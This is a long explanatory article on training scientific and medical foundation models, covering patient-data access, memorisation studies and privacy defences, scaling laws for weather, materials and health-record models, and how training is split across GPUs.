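Google made MedGemma by taking Gemma 3, a general-purpose model it had already trained on text and images, and training it further on medical material. The first version came out in 2025. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) reports that Google trained the 27-billion-parameter version on medical texts, questions with answers, coded patient records, and images such as chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. Version 1.5 has 4 billion parameters and the same structure as Gemma 3, with a 400-million-parameter image encoder specialised for medicine.

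For an X-ray with a written report, the image encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which the language model processes as if they were words. The language model then learns to predict the report one token at a time, with the same loss as for health records. After training, the model can draft a report for a new X-ray or answer a question about it.

Developers usually train text-only medical models in two steps. In continued pre-training, the model predicts the next token in medical articles, guidelines or clinical notes. In fine-tuning, it learns from questions or cases with known answers. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The model's first suggestion was the correct diagnosis for 54.8% of new patients,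 up from 48.6% before fine-tuning.

Medical training does not guarantee better performance. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma often came second, but medical models as a group did no better than general-purpose ones.

### Who may use the data

Researchers normally need approval from an ethics board and the hospital before they train models on patient records. Whether patients must also consent depends on the country and the data. UK Biobank's participants consented to research when they joined. In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA does not require consent to use properly de-identified records, which helps explain how Cosmos grew to hundreds of millions of patients. Denmark's registries cover the entire population, and a personal identification number links each person's records across them.

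Many data holders also require researchers to work inside an enclave, a secure computing system that does not let them copy the records out. It can then be easier to move the model than the data. Shmatko and colleagues took the trained Delphi-2M to the Danish registries, so neither country had to send its records to the other. Hospitals can also train a model together without pooling their records.

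MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection of American hospital records, is the usual choice for researchers without a hospital partner. To get access, they must complete a research ethics course and sign an agreement on how they will use the data. The current release covers about 365,000 patients, roughly 0.3% of the number that Epic used.

According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only people who are affiliated with a participating organisation and approved by it can use the Cosmos database directly, and nobody can buy access. This excludes drug companies, as well as universities whose partner hospitals use another company's software. Access to the data gives health systems a reason to join. Advocate Health (2026), for example, presented its adoption of Cosmos as a way to give its researchers data on millions of patients.

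Partnerships between one company and one hospital network can also restrict access to training data. Providence's slides gave Microsoft's researchers more than six times as many image tiles as TCGA contains, and competitors cannot simply download them. Xu and colleagues note that developers who pre-train on large collections of real patient data usually keep the resulting models private.

Some funders are paying for data that anyone can use. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation for open datasets in the life sciences. One grant goes to the University of North Carolina, which will measure hundreds of tumours and publish the de-identified results for research on personalised cancer vaccines.

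### Memorised patient data

A trained model can reproduce parts of its training data, so releasing the model may also release information about patients. Li and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned on Yale records. They deliberately left names and dates in the records to see how many the model would reproduce. They gave the model the opening of each training record, had it continue the text, and counted how often at least 30 tokens in a row matched the original.

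With an opening of 50 tokens, 2.3% of the continuations contained such a match, and with 500 tokens, 28% did. Some of these matches are only standard phrases, since the model without fine-tuning also matched 7% of the time at 500 tokens. But the 10,000 continuations also contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information from the patients' notes: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. An attacker would need part of a patient's record to run this test, which limits the danger, but someone with one page of a record could use it to learn more.

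Models of coded events have shown much weaker memorisation. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. A correct prediction about one of these patients is weak evidence of memorisation, because the model may have inferred it from common patterns of disease. The researchers therefore trained a second copy on sequences that each ended with a random label, A or B. The label is unrelated to the patient's health, so the model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

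The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500, equal to chance, for other patients. The model had memorised something, but too little to reveal any one patient's label reliably. The researchers also overtrained a model on 1,000 patients to check that the test could detect strong memorisation, and that model's AUC was 1.000.

Stibbe and colleagues also tried to extract a real diagnosis from the model without labels. They gave it the shortest opening of a patient's record that distinguished the patient from everyone else in the training data, and had it continue the record 20 times. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for patients with depression in the training data and 16.8% for those outside it, so there was no sign of a leak. The test could have missed some leaks, because a depression diagnosis can come later in a record than the continuations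 reached.

Li and colleagues used free text, far fewer patients and a much larger model, any of which may have caused the difference between the two studies. The result with 1,000 patients suggests that the number of patients matters a good deal, but neither study varied one factor at a time.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker would need to know about a patient, using another model trained on MIMIC-IV. The model never confidently predicted a sensitive diagnosis from a person's age and other basic details alone. When given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients as having mental health conditions, and 72% of them did.

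Many such predictions follow from ordinary medical reasoning. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, which is common in people with HIV. It is harder to explain why the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls and no recorded sign of heavy drinking. To test for memorisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues propose making a small change to the prompt, such as to the patient's age, and running it again. If the prediction disappears, the model has probably memorised that patient. They recommend extra care with patients who have rare diagnoses or are over 85, because these patients are easier to identify.

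### Defences

De-identification is the standard first step, but software misses some details. Li and colleagues read 200 of their model's outputs that overlapped with the training records and found 30 identifying details that an automatic tool had overlooked. Most of these gave only the patient's sex. They also found 98 sensitive details that the usual definition of protected information does not cover, including family tragedies and histories of drug and alcohol use.

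Stopping training early helps only a little to limit memorisation. In the Yale experiment, memorisation had already risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so a developer who stops early enough to avoid memorisation also loses some accuracy.

Developers can also remove duplicate passages, since models memorise repeated text more easily. But Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that similar but not identical passages also add to memorisation, by up to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. Ordinary de-duplication leaves these passages in place, and clinical notes contain many of them because doctors copy and edit earlier notes.

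A stronger method is differentially private training, which limits how much any one patient's data can affect each parameter update and adds random noise to the update. This puts a mathematical bound on what the model can reveal about any one patient, but usually makes the model less accurate.

Another option is to train on artificial patients. Shmatko and colleagues had Delphi-2M generate complete health histories from birth and trained a new model on these alone. Its average AUC on real people was 0.74, compared with about 0.76 for the original. The artificial histories resembled those of the training participants no more closely than other real people's histories did, which suggests that the model was not copying individuals.

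Epic keeps its model, Curiosity, on its own systems and lets researchers query it. Epic (2026) says the model contains no identifiable personal information. This does not rule out the kind of leak Tonekaboni and colleagues describe, in which someone who already knows part of a patient's history learns a sensitive diagnosis.

### Which models outsiders can obtain

| Model | Medical training data | What outsiders can get |
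|---|---|---|
| Curiosity (Epic) | Coded records of 118 million patients | No weights; researchers at Cosmos organisations can use it in a virtual lab |
| Delphi-2M | Diagnoses of 402,799 UK Biobank participants | A published design that groups with access to UK Biobank can train themselves |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,189 slides from Providence | Weights and code |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Text, images, scans and slides | Weights |
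| Yale's fine-tuned Llama 3 | 10,000 inpatient records | Code only |

Li and colleagues published the models they had trained on public datasets. Epic opened its virtual lab to researchers from Cosmos organisations in February 2026.

Open weights let others build on data they could not obtain themselves. *A new approach combining a whole-slide foundation model and gradient boosting*, for example, uses Prov-GigaPath to predict from skin cancer slides whether a tumour has a BRAF mutation, which helps doctors choose a drug. MedGemma's weights are also free to download, but Google intends them for research and development, and anyone who wants to use the model on patients has to adapt and validate it first.

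## How much do more data and larger models help?

The best size for a model depends heavily on how much data it can learn from, as the contrast between Epic's billion-parameter model and the far smaller Delphi-2M suggests. Developers usually estimate that size from a series of small training runs before they pay for a large one.

### Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

Over a wide range of budgets, each tenfold increase in training compute tends to cut the loss by about the same percentage. Researchers describe this pattern with a formula, called a scaling law:

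loss = k × C^(−γ)

Here C is the training compute in FLOPs, and researchers choose k and γ to fit their test runs. With γ = 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.2) = 0.63. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie on a straight line. Developers extend the line to estimate the loss of a larger run before they train it, though the pattern may not continue.

A fixed amount of computation can train a larger model or train a smaller one on more tokens. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough to train a model of 10 million parameters on a trillion tokens, or a model of a billion parameters on 10 billion. The first model may be too small to make use of so much data, and the second may be trained on too little data to set its parameters well. The combination of model size and token count that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of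 computation is called compute-optimal.

A common formula treats the two shortfalls separately:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. If compute, C, is proportional to N × D, the best model size grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best amount of data as C^(a/(a+b)). If b is much larger than a, the error from limited data falls quickly as data are added, so most additional compute should go into a larger model.

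To find the exponents, researchers fix a computing budget and train models of several sizes within it, giving the small models more data and the large ones less. A graph of loss against model size is U-shaped, and its lowest point marks the best size for that budget. They repeat this for other budgets and fit a power law through the lowest points.

The best-known result comes from language models. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found instead that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, summarise this finding as roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, which at that ratio means 1.4 trillion tokens and about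 6 × 10²³ FLOPs. It outperformed much larger models trained on less text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that the Chinchilla rule assumes every token is new. That was a reasonable assumption for web text in 2022, but scientific datasets often run out much sooner.

### The Berkeley Lab study

Earlier evidence on weather models was mixed. Aurora's developers had reported steady gains from larger models, while a 2024 comparison of several network designs on a coarser grid found that the gains stalled at small model sizes. Subramanian and colleagues set out to measure the balance of model size and training data that gives the best results for a given amount of computing, using their plain transformer and ERA5.

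Subramanian and colleagues trained 15 models with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The usual method needs a separate run for every combination of size and budget, because the learning rate falls gradually to zero on a schedule set by the length of the run. They instead kept the learning rate constant and lowered it to zero only in the last 5% of steps. After recording the loss, they went back to the version of the model saved just before that drop and continued training to the next budget. This gave results at 57 different lengths from 15 training runs. The shortcut also gave a slightly lower loss than the usual schedule in direct comparisons.

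The best model size and the best number of training examples grew as follows:

parameters ∝ C^0.584
examples ∝ C^0.431

Ten times the compute therefore calls for 10^0.584 = 3.8 times the parameters and 10^0.431 = 2.7 times the examples. For text, Chinchilla's equal split would give about 3.2 times as many of each. A state the model trains on twice counts as two examples.

The loss fell as C^(−0.217), where C is compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 39%, and halving it took about 24 times the compute. Because the loss is a squared error, the typical forecast error fell by less, about 22% for each tenfold increase in compute.

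Ten times the compute cut the squared error in air pressure and in the height of pressure levels by about 60%, but the squared error in humidity by only 35 to 38%. This may be because humidity varies over shorter distances than pressure, though Subramanian and colleagues did not test this. Weighting some variables more heavily in the loss barely changed the overall exponents.

Larger compute budgets also improved the forecasts. Models with large budgets kept the shape of Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in October 2019, when they started three or five days ahead, while those with small budgets lost it. Two of the poor forecasts came from networks whose training had stopped too early, and those networks produced cleaner maps after more training. After fine-tuning over eight steps, the best model at the highest budget, with 204 million parameters, matched GraphCast using about a twelfth of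 the FLOPs.

At the two highest budgets, the U-shaped curves became flatter and fitted the data less well. The best size is therefore less certain, but choosing a somewhat wrong size makes little difference.

### Two runs beyond the fitted range

Subramanian and colleagues then tested the law at compute budgets larger than any they had used to fit it. The law gave a model size of 379 million parameters for 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.23 billion for 2.25 × 10²¹ FLOPs. They trained models of 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters, and both ended with a higher loss than the law predicted.

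At 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a model close to the best size had a loss of 0.0068 on the validation year, 2017, which the researchers had kept out of training. The larger run used 75 times as much compute, so under the law its loss should have been about 0.0027, but it levelled off at around 0.005.

The researchers attribute this to the models running out of new weather data. The 385-million-parameter model went through the years of training data about 6 times and the 1.24-billion-parameter model about 14 times. Weather also changes little from one hour to the next, so the record holds fewer independent examples than its length suggests.

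The training curves support this. Within the fitted range, the loss on the training years and the validation loss on 2017 fell together. In the two larger runs, the training loss came close to the predicted value but the validation loss stopped improving, which is a sign of overfitting.

Regularisation makes it harder for a network to memorise, so it should help if overfitting is the problem. The researchers retrained the largest model with two kinds of stronger regularisation. Dropout switched off a random 10% of the network's internal values at each step, and weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. The gap between training and validation loss narrowed, but the validation loss levelled off near 0.006, slightly worse than before. The researchers stopped the run after about 120,000 of the original 288,000 steps.

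Regularisation reduced memorisation without improving the forecasts, which is consistent with the network having little more to learn from the data but does not prove it. The researchers tried one stronger setting, and the largest model was too expensive to tune, so they do not rule out gains from other settings. They also could not avoid repetition by fitting the law only to runs that made a single pass through the data, because too few budgets then showed a clear lowest point.

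### Average error and single variables

A model that is more accurate at six hours ahead may not improve by the same amount at ten days. Kiefer and colleagues, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee, tested this with the Berkeley design and training method. They ran forecasts of up to ten days for 2018 to 2022 and fitted a separate scaling law for each forecast length and each of the 71 variables. Kiefer is also an author of the Berkeley study, so the two studies are not independent.

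For the error averaged over all variables, the law fit six-hour forecasts very well, with an R² near 1. R² is 1 when every point lies exactly on the line and close to 0 when the line explains almost none of the variation. It fell to its lowest at about eight days and then recovered somewhat. The exponent also shrank towards zero as forecasts got longer, so additional compute reduced ten-day errors by a much smaller percentage than six-hour errors. One likely reason is that small errors in the starting state grow regardless of the network's size.

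The average hid large differences between variables. The law fitted many single variables poorly at long range, including north–south wind near the surface, humidity high in the atmosphere and temperature at some middle and upper levels. For low-level north–south wind, the relation between error and data broke down in forecasts beyond about seven and a half days. Model size predicted the errors of single variables more reliably than the amount of data or compute did.

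Because the scaling law fits these variables poorly, nobody can use it to predict how much a larger model would improve their forecasts, though larger models do not necessarily forecast them worse. A flood forecaster who needs humidity a week ahead therefore learns little from a scaling law for average error. Kiefer and colleagues suggest weighting variables differently in the loss and training with longer forecasts in mind.

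Subramanian and colleagues note that ensemble models may scale differently from these, which make one forecast at a time.

### Atoms and health records

Wood and colleagues ran a similar study before training UMA, with compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Their network uses about 270 FLOPs per parameter for each atom, compared with six per parameter for each token in a transformer, because it processes each atom's bonds to about 30 neighbours and reuses its parameters many times. For networks without a mixture of experts, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.61 and the best number of training atoms as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget.

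The team planned to use about 10²² FLOPs, a hundred times as many as in the largest test. For that budget, the best size under the law was about 700 million parameters, so the team built UMA-L, its largest network without experts, to that size. One pass through the data, about 50 billion atoms, takes 270 × 700 million × 50 billion ≈ 10²² FLOPs, so the budget was enough for about one pass.

More passes through the data helped at first, but too many led to overfitting, so the team stopped after two or three. It also found signs that the largest model was too large for its data. UMA-L had the lowest force errors on alloys of up to six metals, but its energy error was 24.8 meV per atom, against 19.0 for the medium model. After fine-tuning, all three sizes scored 0.92 or 0.93 on Matbench Discovery, though they ranged from 6 million to 700 million active parameters. Wood and colleagues suspect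 that the amount of data sets the limit, whether or not the model uses a mixture of experts.

Training on more varied data helped. Networks of UMA-L's size often overfitted on forces when the team trained them on one dataset at a time, but the network trained on all five datasets did not. The scaling study covered only the first stage of training, not the later fine-tuning on energy slopes.

Waxler and colleagues trained models of ten sizes, from 2 million to a billion parameters, on health records at four compute budgets. The optimal number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.520 and the optimal number of tokens as C^0.512, almost the same as for text. But the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, 50 times Chinchilla's.

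| Training data | Best size grows as | Best amount of data grows as | Ten times the compute calls for | Data per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Chinchilla, 2022) | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 × parameters, 3.2 × data | 20 tokens |
| Weather (ERA5) | C^0.584 | C^0.431 | 3.8 × parameters, 2.7 × data | about 360 tokens at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Atoms (UMA) | C^0.61 | C^0.39 | 4.1 × parameters, 2.5 × data | about 70 atoms at 10²² FLOPs |
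| Health records (Epic) | C^0.520 | C^0.512 | 3.3 × parameters, 3.3 × data | about 1,000 tokens |

The last column counts data again each time it is repeated, and its units differ between fields. It therefore shows how each field should divide its own budget, but it can't be used to rank the fields.

At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a billion-parameter model needs a trillion tokens. Epic's training set has about 136 billion tokens, and the largest model processed 1.7 trillion in about 12 passes. The largest Berkeley model made only slightly more passes, yet Waxler and colleagues report no similar plateau.

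The amount of unique data per parameter may explain the contrast. Epic's largest model had about 136 unique tokens per parameter, while Berkeley's 1.24-billion-parameter model had about 17. The Berkeley models that did not overfit had far more, including one with 115 million parameters that had about 190.

Lower training loss also led to better medical predictions. The gains on each task followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the task neared its limit. Most tasks had not reached that limit. Simulating more timelines for each patient helped too, with gains levelling off at about 64.

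### Making repeated data work

Several groups argue that the usual training recipe causes overfitting and that models can learn far more from a fixed dataset. Lovelace and colleagues, at Cornell University, added a penalty for repeated data to the scaling law for text. In their experiments, strong weight decay cut that penalty by about 70%. Even so, more passes over the data eventually did harm, and a larger model was then a better use of compute.

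Q Labs, a research company, goes further. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, present a law for text whose overfitting term is

P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

R is the number of passes over the data, U the number of unique tokens and N the number of parameters, while the other symbols are fitted constants. The penalty is zero with a single pass, because R − 1 is zero, and it grows with more passes and with more parameters relative to the data. To limit the penalty, Vegesna and colleagues raise weight decay as models grow and average the predictions of several models. The improvement from averaging is a separate gain in the law.

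With these changes, the best model size for a fixed dataset keeps growing with compute. Under Chinchilla's rule, the best size for 5 trillion tokens is 250 billion parameters. Under the Q Labs law, it is about 7,000 times larger at 10²⁹ FLOPs, counting all the models in the average. That is more than 100,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The recommended training settings stayed near their best only up to 16 times the compute used for fitting, so the 7,000-fold figure is a long extrapolation.

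In November 2026, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, also from Q Labs, tested nearly the same recipe directly on scientific data in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*. They used three kinds of data: DNA, molecules written as SMILES strings, and crystals written in a text format that lists the atoms and their positions.

The main part of the recipe is snapshot ensembling. Training runs in 64 cycles. In each one the learning rate starts high, falls to 8% of its peak and then jumps back up, while weight decay rises. The program saves a copy of the model, called a snapshot, at the end of every cycle. The jump pushes the parameters away from where they had settled, so each snapshot tends to make somewhat different mistakes. The program averages the snapshots' probabilities to predict the next symbol.

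Suppose one snapshot gives the right symbol a 90% probability in one place and 10% in another, and a second snapshot does the opposite. Each has an average loss of (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20. Averaging their predictions gives the right symbol a 50% probability in both places, for a loss of 0.69. The loss is very high for confident errors, and averaging reduces it where the snapshots do not make the same error.

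The other main part, looping, passes the input through the same layers several times. The molecular model has 12 different blocks of layers, 10 of which run three times, so every token makes 32 passes through a block. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the data. The recipe also has two smaller parts. In each cycle, the model also learns to match the previous snapshot's predictions, and the program adds random noise to the parameters before the next cycle starts.

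Satheesh and colleagues found that an established model, trained in its usual way, would need up to 56 times as much unique data to reach the same result for molecules, and up to 24 times as much for both DNA and crystals. When they removed one part of the recipe at a time on molecules, they found that averaging and looping accounted for most of the gain. Looping mattered more as the dataset grew, and learning from the previous snapshot mattered most when data were scarcest.

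The gains carried over to other tasks. After fine-tuning, the molecular model beat NovoMolGen on all eight tasks from MoleculeNet, a standard set of chemistry tests, although NovoMolGen had about 350 times as much pre-training data. The DNA model matched a model with about 800 times as much data on a set of genome tasks. The crystal model, with only 10 million unique tokens, predicted material properties better than its baseline.

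The data multiples look larger than the improvement in loss. With 20 million unique molecular tokens, the baseline, which already repeated its data with tuned settings, had a loss of 0.6095. Single snapshots reached about 0.600, and the average of all 64 reached 0.5935, which is 2.6% below the baseline. When more data lower a baseline's loss only slowly, the baseline needs many times more data to match even a small gain. That gain may still matter in practice, as the fine-tuning results suggest.

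The full average requires running 64 models, each with looped layers, for every prediction. That is fast enough for scoring a list of molecules, but too slow for an interatomic potential that must supply forces at millions of time steps. The tests also used sequences of symbols and datasets of millions of tokens, whereas ERA5's training years contain about 22 billion tokens of continuous measurements. Satheesh and colleagues did not try the recipe on weather, so it is not known whether it would have worked for the 1.24-billion-parameter run. Subramanian and colleagues tried two remedies, weight decay and dropout, neither of which is a main part of the recipe.

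### Which fields are short of data, and which of compute

Either compute or data can limit a weather model, depending on how much compute is used for training. Up to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly two passes through ERA5 for a 204-million-parameter model, more compute brought predictable gains. Beyond that, data became the tighter limit, at least for this design. ERA6's finer grid will supply more values for each hour, but for the same past weather. Adding other kinds of Earth data, as Aurora's developers did, increases variety, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend testing that next.

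Computing power limits the supply of training data for interatomic potentials, because every label comes from a quantum calculation. A group with more computing power might gain more by adding kinds of structures that the datasets lack than by training a larger network on the existing data.

Chemical language models have plenty of molecular structures to train on but few measurements. MoleculeNet has between 1,500 and 450,000 labelled molecules per task. Training repeatedly on the same structures may improve the starting point for fine-tuning, but it adds no measurements. Crystal structures are scarcer than molecular ones. Satheesh and colleagues count just over two million in public collections, so better use of repeated data can help more there.

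In medicine, the benefit of more data and larger models depends on who is training the model. Epic's models were still improving at the largest size it trained, so Epic could use more data and still larger models. A team with data on a few hundred thousand patients runs short of data first, as shown by Delphi-2M, which performed best at a small size.

The shortage of compute is clearest for satellite images. AlphaEarth's training went through its images only about three times, and OlmoEarth's training set is a small sample of the public archives. None of the scaling studies above covers satellite images, so how much a larger model would gain from those archives remains to be measured.

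## How is training split across many processors?

Meta trained its interatomic potential UMA on 256 GPUs for 21 days, according to *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One GPU would have needed almost 15 years. Some models also do not fit in the memory of a single GPU. Developers therefore divide the work among many processors, and the best way to divide it depends on what fills the memory.

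### Parameters and activations

Training keeps two kinds of data in memory. Parameter memory holds the parameters, their gradients, and two running averages per parameter that the usual training method uses to set the size of each update. That is four numbers, or 16 bytes, per parameter, so a model of 40 billion parameters needs 640 GB, while the GPUs in the supercomputers below have 64 to 128 GB each.

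Activation memory holds the intermediate results, called activations, that each layer computes for each token. The program must keep them until it computes the gradients, because a layer's gradient depends on that layer's input. In the one-parameter network, the gradient was 2 × (6 − 10) × 2, where the last 2 is the input. The program computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, so it needs the first layer's activations until the end.

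A quarter-degree weather map has 720 × 1,440 = 1,036,800 points once developers drop one row at a pole. It has the same number of tokens if each point is a token (patch size 1). Patches of 4 × 4 points reduce this to 180 × 360 = 64,800 tokens. A 6,000-word article has roughly 8,000 tokens.

The smallest version of AERIS, Argonne's weather model, has 1.3 billion parameters, which take up about 21 GB with their gradients and running averages. In every layer, it briefly expands each token to 9,216 numbers of 2 bytes each. The table shows how much memory these numbers take up in one layer.

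| Input | Tokens | Memory for one layer's expanded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| An article of 6,000 words | 8,000 | 0.15 GB |
| A weather map, patch size 4 | 64,800 | 1.2 GB |
| A weather map, patch size 1 | 1,036,800 | 19 GB |

At patch size 1, a single layer therefore needs nearly as much memory as all the parameters, and the network has many layers. High-resolution weather models usually run out of memory because of their activations, whereas language models usually run out because of their parameters. Larger patches would reduce memory use, but Hatanpää and colleagues note that transformer forecasts tend to improve as patches shrink.

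One remedy is activation checkpointing, in which the program discards most activations and recomputes them when the gradient calculation reaches their layer. Since the prediction takes two of the six FLOPs per parameter per token, computing it twice adds about a third to the total computation.

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes different examples. The GPUs then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. Because they communicate only once per step, this is the simplest split and usually the first one developers use.

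Data parallelism doesn't get around a GPU's memory limit, because each GPU still holds the full model and all the activations for its example. Batch size, the number of examples per update, also limits data parallelism, since a batch of 16 can use at most 16 copies of the model. Developers can raise the batch size, but then the model gets fewer updates in each pass through the data. With 350,000 hourly weather states, a batch of 16 gives about 22,000 updates per pass and a batch of 1,960 gives about 180.

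Very large batches also tend to produce models that do worse on new data. For atmospheric models, this starts at around 16 to 32 examples per batch, according to Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues (2026) in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling*.

### Sharding the parameters

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) reduces the memory each GPU needs for parameters. In *ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain it with two GPUs. Each GPU stores half of the parameters and receives its own training examples. Before computing the model's output, the GPUs send each other their halves, so both briefly have the full set. They exchange halves again to compute gradients. They then average the gradients, and each keeps only the half for its own parameters.

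The temporary full copy can be too large to fit in memory, so developers gather the parameters of one layer at a time and discard them before moving on. Without this and other optimizations, ORBIT's 113-billion-parameter version ran out of memory on 512 GPUs. Gathering layer by layer was enough to make it run, at 0.97 seconds per example. Switching to 16-bit numbers cut that to 0.49 seconds, and fetching the next parameters while the GPUs were still computing cut it to 0.40.

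FSDP does little to reduce the memory used by activations because each GPU still runs its own examples through every layer. The activations for a weather map of a million tokens take up the same memory whether the GPU stores all of the model's parameters or a hundredth of them.

### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer. Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying an input x by one matrix A and then by another, B. The program can give each GPU some columns of A and the matching rows of B:

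xAB = xA₁B₁ + xA₂B₂

Suppose x is (1, 2). The first GPU holds the first column of A, (1, 2), and the first row of B, which is 2. It computes (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) × 2 = 10. The second GPU holds the second column, (3, 0), and the second row, which is 4. It computes (1 × 3 + 2 × 0) × 4 = 12. They add their results to get 22, the same answer one GPU would get with both full matrices.

In tensor parallelism, unlike in FSDP, no GPU ever assembles the full matrices. But the GPUs have to add up their partial results in every layer, so developers usually keep each group within one node, a single computer whose GPUs have fast links to one another. Standard tensor parallelism also cannot use more GPUs than the transformer has attention heads, the separate comparisons of tokens that run side by side in each layer. ORBIT's largest version has 64 heads.

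Tensor parallelism also saves little activation memory. The GPUs split the expanded numbers inside the layer, but each still holds the layer's complete input and output for every token.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. Each group of GPUs, called a stage, holds a few consecutive layers. Each stage passes its activations to the next and later receives gradients back. Messages travel only between neighbouring stages, so this works well across nodes. The number of stages cannot exceed the number of layers.

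Idle time is the main drawback. With a single example, 19 stages of a 20-stage pipeline wait while one works. Developers therefore send many examples through in a row before each update. If every stage takes equally long, M examples need M + S − 1 time slots to pass through S stages, so the share of time each stage spends working is

M / (M + S − 1)

In a 20-stage pipeline, each stage is busy 5% of the time with one example and 88% with 140. Pipeline parallelism helps a model fit into memory, but it is efficient only with large batches, which developers of weather models want to avoid.

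### Sequence parallelism

Sequence parallelism splits the tokens across GPUs. In the version called Ulysses, with 12 GPUs, each starts with a twelfth of the tokens. Before an attention step, the GPUs exchange data so that each has the data for every token, but for only a twelfth of the attention heads. Each head can then compare all the tokens on one GPU. After the attention step, the GPUs exchange data again to return to the original split.

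This divides the activations by 12, but every GPU still needs all the parameters of the layers it runs. Every GPU also communicates with every other twice per attention step, so developers tend to keep these groups within a node. The total computation does not fall either. If every token of a patch-size-1 weather map attends to every other, each layer makes more than a trillion comparisons, however many GPUs share them.

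### Spatial parallelism

Spatial (or domain) parallelism assigns each GPU a region of the map. The GPU loads only its own region from disk and stores only that region's activations. Layers that combine nearby points need data from beyond the border, so neighbouring GPUs exchange strips of data, called halos, along the edges of their regions.

Splitting training across processors works best when each layer compares only nearby points. Attention over the whole globe would require every GPU to exchange data with all the others. A Swin transformer avoids this by comparing points only within small windows. With windows of 60 × 60 points, a quarter-degree map has 288 windows, and each layer makes 3.7 billion comparisons instead of more than a trillion.

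Large training runs combine several of these splits. Developers assign the splits that need the most communication to GPUs in the same node and spread data parallelism over the whole machine, because its copies of the model communicate least.

### ORBIT: a very large model on a coarse map

Most of these techniques were built for language models, and ORBIT applied them to climate data in 2024. Its maps had only 128 × 256 points, about a thirtieth as many as a quarter-degree map, so the model's parameters took up much of the memory even though each map had up to 91 variables.

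Wang and colleagues combined FSDP with tensor parallelism. With four GPUs, for example, one pair stores the left half of matrix A and the other pair stores the right half, with each half split between the pair's two GPUs. To compute with its half, a pair gathers only that half, so no GPU ever assembles the full matrix.

On 512 GPUs, the largest model that fitted into memory had 20 billion parameters with FSDP alone, 73 billion with tensor parallelism alone and 143 billion with both. The fastest combination used tensor groups of 8 GPUs, the number in one node of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, and FSDP groups of 64. It was 25 times as fast as tensor groups of 256 and FSDP groups of 2, which had to send far more data between nodes.

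The team then ran the 113-billion-parameter model on 49,152 GPUs at 0.68 exaflops, or 0.68 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, one pass through the 1.2 million simulated climate states in the training data took 0.8 hours. A 10-billion-parameter version reached 1.6 exaflops.

The team's published forecasts came from a model with 115 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest. In training tests, the two largest models had a lower training loss than the two smallest after 2.5 passes through the data. In fine-tuning for 30-day forecasts, the 10-billion-parameter model reached about the same accuracy with 32,800 examples as the 115-million-parameter model did with 76,000. There are no published forecast scores for the 113-billion-parameter model.

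### ORBIT-2: independent tiles

ORBIT-2 turns coarse maps into finer ones, a task called downscaling, rather than forecasting. In *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) needed to handle very long inputs, which FSDP, tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism were not designed for. The longest sequence they found for an image transformer using sequence parallelism was 188,000 tokens.

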